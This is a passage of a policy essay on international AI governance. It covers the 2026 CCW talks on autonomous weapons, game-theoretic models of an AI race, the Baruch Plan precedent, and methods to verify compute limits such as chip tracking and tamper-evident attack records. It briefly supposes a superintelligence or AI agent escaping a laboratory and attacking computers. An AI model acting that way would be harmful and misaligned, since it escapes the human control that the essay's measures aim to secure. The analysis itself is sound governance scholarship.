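Shipping has had this problem for decades, because owners can register their ships in countries with lax rules. Ports eventually responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves and detaining the unsafe ones. Supporters of limited institutions can propose the same solution for AI. A developer could still choose where to train a model, but would have to follow the rules of any country where it wants to sell it. Jurisdictional certification and LaForge and Orr's plan would both work this way. The only comparable mechanism in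 Thierer's programme is the pressure that multinational companies can put on their suppliers.

A more modest argument for limited institutions is that nobody is offering a strong world regulator, so the alternative to a weak rule is often no rule. A voluntary standard can also become a legal one later. For example, a legislature could require audits more easily if accredited auditors already existed.

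Whether these replies are good enough depends on the danger. If each additional careful developer or army makes the world somewhat safer, as with most accidents, misuse and autonomous weapons, partial membership is worth having. But the danger from superintelligence depends on the least careful developer, who is also the most likely to stay out. A rule about sales also does nothing about a model that its makers never sell, or one that escapes before release.

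### One body or two

If the work is divided, an obvious split is between autonomous weapons and superintelligence, which involve different countries and would need different inspectors. Inspectors of training runs have to understand chips and machine learning and would see company secrets, while weapons inspectors have to understand targeting and the laws of war and would see military secrets. Inspectors of training runs can start by looking for data centres, but weapons inspectors would have to examine software.

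Trager and colleagues want separate processes for civilian and military AI because they expect arms control to progress slowly and don't want civilian rules to wait for it. National governments mostly separate the two as well. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), civilian AI laws frequently exempt defence, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military or national security purposes. Armed forces have their own rules, but governments often don't publish them, so an outsider can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. A single agency would have to work under both systems, and governments that wanted to protect their weapons could keep it out of their data centres as well.

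But separating civilian from military AI doesn't separate superintelligence from autonomous weapons, because militaries could build superintelligence too. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except what states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. A government could therefore take a frontier project out of the civilian regime by moving it into its defence ministry. ICAO's founding treaty also exempts military aircraft. That does little harm because a badly maintained fighter mostly endangers its own pilot, but a superintelligence that escaped from a military laboratory would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a company.

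Two bodies are therefore probably better than one, provided that the body for superintelligence covers every large training run, whoever does it. Such broad coverage would be harder to negotiate than the civilian regime Trager and colleagues propose. As a possible first step, they suggest that the IAIO keep a register of where AI chips are and who owns them. The register would start with civilian chips, but later agreements on military AI could also use the information.

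## Would the leading powers agree to be bound?

Suppose two states must each choose between racing ahead with a dangerous technology and holding back, without knowing what the other will do. Whether an agreement can hold depends on how each state ranks the four possible results. The table gives two possible rankings, in which a higher number means a better result for that state.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
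|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This state restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both get 2 points when they could have had 3 by holding back. More trust wouldn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. Only a penalty larger than that one-point gain would stop it.

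In the assurance game, a state would rather hold back together with its rival than win the race alone. If it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is p, then holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. So each state holds back if it is more than 50% confident that the other will, and inspections that raise its confidence can change its decision.

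That threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If a state expects its rival to use the lead to dominate it, the payoff for holding back alone might be −5 instead of 1, and the state would need to be more than 87.5% confident that its rival would hold back too. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the three outcomes in which somebody races are equally bad, and a state loses nothing by holding back even when it distrusts its rival.

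People who disagree about whether the great powers would accept limits partly disagree about which game those powers believe they are in. Thierer's prediction that no major power will restrict itself describes a prisoner's dilemma, while most advocates of a treaty describe something closer to an assurance game. Governments' promises don't settle the matter. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in an assurance game, a state that plans to race wants its rival to hold back, because its payoff is then 3 instead of 2. It will therefore make the same promises as an honest state. What states do when an agreement might require them to give something up is better evidence, and the talks on autonomous weapons provide twelve years of it.

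### Talks on autonomous weapons since 2014

The parties to the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. At their 2021 review conference they couldn't agree on any steps towards new law, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority that included the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". In 2023 the parties gave their expert group a new mandate to agree on the elements of an instrument, but left open what kind of instrument it would be (UNODA, 2025).

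The group had until 2026. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC wanted states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the same year. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suspected that some states wanted a long mandate to keep the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, from taking up the subject.

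The chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, just over half of its members.

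The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but the text had become weaker. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

The consensus also hid disagreements about meaning. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a breakthrough but its description of the weapons only a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That left out, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text covers components "operating together". The chair said the new phrase means the same and avoids a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. But in a modern network,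 different sensors may find the target on different days, so under the new phrase a piece of equipment could count as part of an autonomous weapon only some of the time. States could leave this unresolved because the text wasn't binding.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

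The ICRC accurately cites the votes of these 163 states as a call to negotiate, but they are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they look. The resolution is non-binding, and an "instrument" can be too. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states don't belong to it. Support also hasn't grown since 2023, when 164 states backed the first such resolution, but the opponents have changed. India voted against the 2023 resolution but not against the 2026 one, while the United States voted for the earlier one and against the later one.

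### Five days in November

States arrived at the Review Conference in Geneva with rival timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, had proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States wanted five years to sort out a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

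The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about procedure. Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society groups join the debate, so states spent much of the week talking informally behind closed doors, as Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* recounts. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the proposed mandate:

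- **Early in the week:** a clear majority backs negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028.
- **Thursday evening:** the draft offers "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon:** a new draft proposes a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law. Hardly anyone seems to know what a framework protocol is.
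- **Friday night:** this becomes "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday:** the draft says only that states will negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3.30 a.m.:** "elaborate" has replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone.

The final mandate gives the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whereas the 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. It leaves the instrument's legal nature undecided, and the group will make recommendations on that, including whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. But a single objection can stop the group from recommending a protocol or the parties from adopting one.

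Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Løvold, whose newsletter is published by a pro-treaty advocacy group, concludes that states serious about the problem will have to negotiate elsewhere.

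The CCW's history gives his pessimism some support. Its parties last banned a type of weapon in 1995 and last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

### Who objected to what

The reports on the conference agree that Russia opposed the observers and the word "negotiate". It reportedly also opposed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes that the head of the Russian delegation is said to have told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

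The accounts disagree about the United States. Løvold's headline blames the United States and Russia equally. But diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept while the Russians filibustered, and one diplomat told AFP, in the story on Head Topics, that only one delegation actively opposed a process focused on negotiations. These accounts can be reconciled, because the United States opposed a commitment to binding rules, while Russia opposed even starting negotiations. Løvold's own account of the last hours mentions only Russian objections.

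Israel's role in the talks is unclear. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) both list it with the United States and Russia as an opponent of binding commitments, but another CNA report on the same outcome names only the other two countries. Israel voted against the October resolution, so it probably opposed a binding mandate too, but none of these reports describes anything it did at the talks.

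Bot Mutiny's summary adds South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany to the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or being willing to accept one. Britain, France and Germany fit both descriptions only if they would have let negotiations on a protocol begin while hoping for a weaker outcome.

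Under the consensus rule, once one state objects, the others don't have to, so far more states may have been willing to block a treaty than spoke up in November. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "nobody's innocent" and hinted that other countries were behind Russia.

Russia's behaviour looks more like that of a state in a prisoner's dilemma than one in an assurance game. A state in an assurance game should be willing to negotiate, since it might learn that its rivals would hold back, and Russia could still have vetoed the result under the CCW's rules. A state that expects to race whatever its rivals do has less to gain from talks and may worry that a draft treaty would embarrass it. But Russia is fighting a war in which both sides use increasingly autonomous drones, so its behaviour may not be a good guide to how other powers would act, or how Russia would act in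 peacetime. Ukraine, which has tested such weapons, was reportedly open to a protocol. That would make sense if it preferred mutual restraint, although it risked nothing by saying so as long as Russia was certain to object.

Agreement also gets harder as the number of countries grows. If a country has seven possible enemies and is 90% confident that each will comply, independently of the others, it can be only 48% confident that all seven will. This matters less for rules that are worth having even when some states break them, such as a ban on weapons that target people, though military leaders may disagree.

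### Treaties without the main military powers

States that want a treaty can write one without the objectors, as they did with the landmine ban. After the CCW's parties agreed in 1996 only to tighten the rules on mines, Canada invited interested governments to return by December 1997 and sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States.

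Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, are an even closer precedent. At the CCW's review conference in 2006, six states proposed a mandate on these weapons and soon had the support of 27 countries, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that monitors such meetings. The European Union offered a weaker alternative in which experts would only make recommendations. Three months later, supporters of a ban met in Oslo, according to the *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Four of the six states (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) were also among the seven that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states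 can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, which is how long that one took.

No law prevents states from repeating this, and campaigners have wanted them to for years. Amnesty International called for committed states to lead a process outside the CCW after an earlier round of talks failed, but no government has yet started one. Many seem to think a treaty without the countries that have the weapons would achieve little. Meyer described the difficulty as one of balance between the countries with the power and those with the majority.

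The landmine treaty suggests that a treaty can influence countries that don't join it. The United States never joined, but for about three decades after the 1991 Gulf War its forces used almost no anti-personnel mines. Treaty members in NATO also had to make sure that joint operations didn't involve them in using mines. But mines were cheap, old weapons that most armies could manage without, yet some European members have since withdrawn from the treaty. Armies expect autonomous weapons to become more important, so it will be harder to embarrass the countries that own them into restraint.

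The effect of a treaty on autonomous weapons would depend heavily on whether Britain, France and Germany joined. All three joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties and destroyed large stocks of both weapons. If they stayed out of this one, its members would mostly be countries that have few autonomous weapons and no plans to build many. The treaty could still set a standard that courts, arms manufacturers and future governments might follow, but it would do little to protect people in Ukraine.

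Against superintelligence, this route would achieve nothing if the United States and China stayed out.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The great powers have sometimes accepted a ban under the consensus rule. In October 1995 the CCW's parties, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had been developing such weapons, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale that year.

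The leading powers gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. An army that could blind a soldier with a laser could usually shoot him instead. The thought of thousands of blinded veterans also disturbed officers as well as the public, and the Pentagon had renounced the weapons a few weeks before the final vote. The protocol still let armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damaged people's eyes by accident.

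The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is similarly narrow, but the comparison with blinding lasers is weakest on military value. Armies had substitutes for blinding lasers, but they have no obvious substitute for software that can pick out soldiers by itself when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The ban therefore looks most achievable for uses that commanders themselves find too risky, such as releasing unpredictable weapons near their own troops.

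The United States and China have already agreed to one limit of this kind. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and nobody verifies compliance, but neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine.

### Superintelligence at the Security Council

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei attended the UN Security Council's discussion of AI and international security on 23 September 2026. Altman said "no one person or company or country" should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Amodei asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as well as common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance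 and a system for reporting serious accidents, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is probably the easiest of these to agree on, for the same reason that the ban on blinding lasers was easy. Almost all states have already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, so they would give up nothing new. Common tests would be harder to agree on, because a model that failed one might have to remain unreleased while a rival's model went on sale.

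Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council that governments shouldn't believe companies that say they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, but a result of the companies' own choices. Companies do choose to race, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also choose, and each chooses badly for the group because the alternative is worse for itself. His argument works better as advice to governments, which can change companies' incentives by making rules for all those in their territory at once, but nobody can do the same for states.

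The United States again rejected any global regulator, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said technology companies couldn't be left to protect the public by themselves, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

China's support for regulation is consistent with either game. A country that is behind has reason to welcome rules that slow the leader, whether or not it would obey them. The American refusal is a little more informative, because President Trump gave the country's lead over China as a reason. A government would argue this way if it thought winning the race was better than calling it off. But he has also dismissed much of the concern about safety, so he may not believe that the race leads anywhere dangerous. If so,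 better evidence of the danger could change his view of the payoffs, though inspections could not.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The day after the council met, Trump received Xi at the White House. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments would set up a regular dialogue on the subject. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while a Chinese statement called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

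A channel for incidents is useful to both governments even if they intend to keep racing. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing would want to know quickly that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. The Cold War hotline served a similar purpose and didn't require either side to give up any missiles. So the agreement to talk is encouraging for handling accidents, but it is only weak evidence that either country would accept limits.

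The two presidents met again in November, at the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the United States, they discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. At the Geneva conference that same week, the American delegation was still unwilling to commit to binding rules. Neither government has announced a limit on training runs or AI capabilities.

The dialogue has one advantage over the CCW, since only two countries need to agree. They are also the two that matter most for superintelligence, so they could make a real difference without waiting for Russia or anyone else. They could then try to bring in other countries, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. But each would have to trust a rival it also competes with over trade, chips and Taiwan. An American president can also abandon his predecessor's promises, as the change in the American vote on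 autonomous weapons illustrates.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The great powers have tried once before to put a new and potentially catastrophic technology under an international authority. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, the authority would control atomic production and could inspect any country. It would punish states that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and get rid of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

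Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each side wanted the other to accept limits first. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted in any authority that decided by majority, because most UN members then sided with the United States.

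At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was as lopsided as the October 2026 vote on autonomous weapons and had as little effect, because the approach depended on Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

A better timetable might not have saved the plan. In August 1945, soon after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have been determined to get one whatever the Americans offered. If so, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, and no sequence of steps would have helped.

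An agreement on superintelligence would avoid part of this problem. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so neither country would have to give one up while the other kept its own. The United States would still be giving up a lead, but Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months in 2025, a much smaller advantage than an atomic monopoly. MIRI's draft also gives the United States and China joint control of the agreement, so neither would face a hostile majority as the Soviet Union did. But joint control means that either could probably block action against itself, which Baruch wanted to prevent.

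The diplomats of 1946 had an easier task in another respect. They were negotiating ten months after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and nobody doubted what the weapon could do. Governments considering limits on superintelligence have to rely on forecasts that experts disagree about.

The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually agree to limits. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, seventeen years after Baruch's speech and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. By then both had large arsenals, and the ban covered only tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

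## Could inspectors tell whether the rules were being kept?

The 1963 test ban covered only what each side could detect, but states don't always insist on being able to check compliance. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight of any kind. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

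Rules without inspectors sometimes work. Gubrud and Altmann point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets. But an army gains little by breaking those bans. A state that secretly built a superintelligence, or secretly let its drones choose their own targets, might expect to gain a great deal, so its rivals would want a way to check whether it was keeping the rules.

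### Chips and uranium

Computing power in general is too common to control, as Thierer argued in contrasting it with uranium. But the useful comparison is between the specialised chips that train frontier models and the enriched uranium that goes into bombs.

Bomb-grade uranium and advanced AI chips are scarce because they are hard to make. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, but less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb, and raising that share takes thousands of centrifuges. Silicon is even more common than uranium ore, yet an H100 chip cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

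Advanced AI chips have fewer producers than enriched uranium does. Around a dozen countries can enrich uranium, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

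Chips are easier to detect when many of them are in one place. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. An enrichment plant can be much smaller than a large data centre, and Iran built one inside a mountain. But uranium leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can pick up by wiping a surface with a cloth, while a few dozen chips in an office leave no such traces.

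Civilian uranium is much easier to control than AI chips. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while bombs typically use about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same chip can be used to run a customer service chatbot in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, without any physical change.

Chip factories and the largest data centres are easier to watch than much of the nuclear industry, so the critics are wrong about those. But they are right that small clusters are hard to find and that it is hard to know what a chip is doing.

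### Following the chips

Inspectors would start at the factories. Scher and colleagues want them to track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared data centre, and to halt production wherever they can't. The 1987 INF treaty on medium-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them. A chip's capabilities are harder to judge by looking at it, but AI chips have far more high-speed memory than the smartphone chips made in some of the same plants, which could help inspectors tell them apart. Monitoring the factories needs governments' permission but little new technology.

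Barnett thinks chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. MIRI's draft treaty would give each country 120 days to register every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s and move it into a declared data centre. Large data centres could stay where they are. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

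Governments can look for undeclared chips with sales records, satellite pictures and data on electricity use. But smugglers don't leave proper records, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips in advance. Even a small gap in the register could be serious. If a country owned a million H100s and declared 99 percent of them, the 10,000 undeclared chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in less than three days.

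Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites could share one training run. Future chips might be able to report their location. Servers in several countries would send each chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Existing chips would have to be found and fitted with an extra processor before they could do this.

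Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them and install cameras to make sure nobody takes them away. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. The IAEA already does similar work at more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

### Telling training from use

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, running at half its peak speed, would reach 10^24 operations in about 56 hours, which is 0.6 percent of a year. Inspectors who could account for 99 percent of its work over a year might still miss a forbidden training run.

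One promising method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but much less when they answer users. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. But it would become less reliable if developers learned to train models over slow connections, and Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on this.

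In another method, which resembles a financial audit, the data centre declares every job its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a sample to see whether the results match. They would have to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the material, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Sealed processors attached to the chips could make some of this unnecessary by comparing each chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

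*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which would provide separate evidence, and suggests a plausible answer to every difficulty it identifies. But engineers would still have to design or find much of the equipment, including devices that monitor network traffic. Governments also can't yet rely on methods for monitoring chips. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that these methods still needed to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that they would have to withstand attacks by states.

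Until inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, they could make sure the chips are switched off. MIRI's draft requires this wherever inspectors can't otherwise be confident about how the chips are being used. It would work today, but it would also take away the services the treaty is supposed to preserve.

If regulators licensed models instead of imposing a halt, inspectors would also have to know that the model they tested was the one the company used. Some chips have a protected mode that could help, because it runs only code both sides have approved and doesn't reveal the model to the testers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government. They also say that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so inspectors could test the right model and still miss what makes it dangerous.

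None of these methods can prove that a model no longer exists. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Barnett points out that a model trained on 100,000 chips may run on just a few, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters.

### A limit that loosens every year

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 16-bit precision, each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about half of that. Such a cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about 14 days and 10^24 in about four years. (At 8-bit precision the chips are twice as fast, which gives the week and the two years mentioned earlier.)

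Better algorithms shorten these times. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer needs only 1/27 of the operations to reach the same ability. The cluster could then take about 54 days to match a model that needs 10^24 operations today. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would take about a week. The table applies the same calculation to other rates, and to models that need 10^26 operations today.

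| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time after three years to match a 10^24 model | Time after three years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 400 years |
| 2 times | 6 months | 50 years |
| 3 times | 54 days | 15 years |
| 6 times | 1 week | 22 months |
| 10 times | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 60 times | 10 minutes | 16 hours |

The last column matters more for safety, because anyone can already download models that took more than 10^24 operations to train. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. At three times a year, a small unmonitored cluster still could not rival frontier models after three years, but at ten times a year it could match one of today's largest models within months.

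Researchers don't know which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found gains of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about ten, but its individual results range from 2 to 400 and it calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they use, so each estimate depends on few models. Most estimates also leave out much of the improvement developers make after initial training.

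The table may exaggerate the danger from small clusters, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements. In one comparison, described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one for training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient for runs of 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a ban on large runs would also slow the measured progress in efficiency. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

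Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and some of that would help small developers. An early model called DistilBERT learned from a larger model and kept 97 percent of its abilities, with about 3 percent of the computing power. If a treaty leaves strong models in circulation, people could still use them to train new models this way, at least in small training runs.

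Any fixed threshold therefore becomes less strict over time, even if nobody breaks it. An authority could lower the threshold, but it would also have to reduce the size of the clusters it leaves unmonitored. If efficiency tripled each year, the 16-chip limit on those clusters would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip after three years to give the same protection, so inspectors would have to search for individual chips. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

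This is why MIRI also wants to restrict research. Controlling chips could probably work for a few years, but after that it depends on controlling ideas, which are much easier to hide and share.

### Researchers and whistleblowers

Interviews with researchers need no new technology. Inspectors could regularly ask the people able to advance the field what they are working on. There are so few of them that a government would struggle to recruit many of the best for a secret project without anyone noticing. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claims, including those about how companies make chips.

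A whistleblower would need a way to reach inspectors without going through the government that may be breaking the rules. MIRI's draft provides for protected reporting channels and rewards. But someone who exposes a state project could face prison, so protecting them might mean resettling them abroad, perhaps with their whole family.

These methods have gaps. Researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them away from its classified research. If AI takes over more of the research, as Amodei says is beginning to happen, inspectors will also have fewer people to interview.

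### Drones that differ only in their software

Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones fairly easily, by looking for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks such a ban would be best for verification, but around 40 countries already had armed drones by then and were unlikely to give them up. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave remotely controlled drones legal, and the same drone can be autonomous or remotely controlled, depending on its software.

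Armies would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their weapons' software. Even if inspectors read it and found nothing forbidden, the army could install a different version after they left. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended research into ways to verify it.

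Autonomous weapons also have no equivalent of the few factories that make AI chips. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot at targets by themselves. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to require extensive tests that would be hard to hide. That may still be true of swarms that attack tanks or warships, but a small drone with simple target-recognition software could need much less testing.

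### Records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann's solution in 2013 was to check attacks afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to choose each target and order each attack, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. Every remotely operated weapon would have to produce evidence that this had happened:

1. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves, possibly with electronic keys that unlock the weapon.
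2. The control station records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. A sealed device at the station computes a hash of this recording and notes the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can work out the recording from it.
4. The station sends the code to a similar device on the weapon, which keeps its own record of when the weapon fired.
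5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes and check the devices. The army keeps the recordings.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for the recording and compute its hash again.

If the codes match, nobody has changed the recording since the attack. The times show whether the command came before the shot. Gubrud and Altmann call the devices "glass boxes" because, unlike black boxes, they would have a publicly known design.

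Altmann's 2024 version adds a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so the recordings no longer reveal anything useful to the enemy. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control.

This is a clever answer to the problem of software, because inspectors never have to read the weapon's code. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the original recording was genuine. Gubrud and Altmann admit it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. Eleven years later, Altmann wrote that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically and that the devices needed development and testing.

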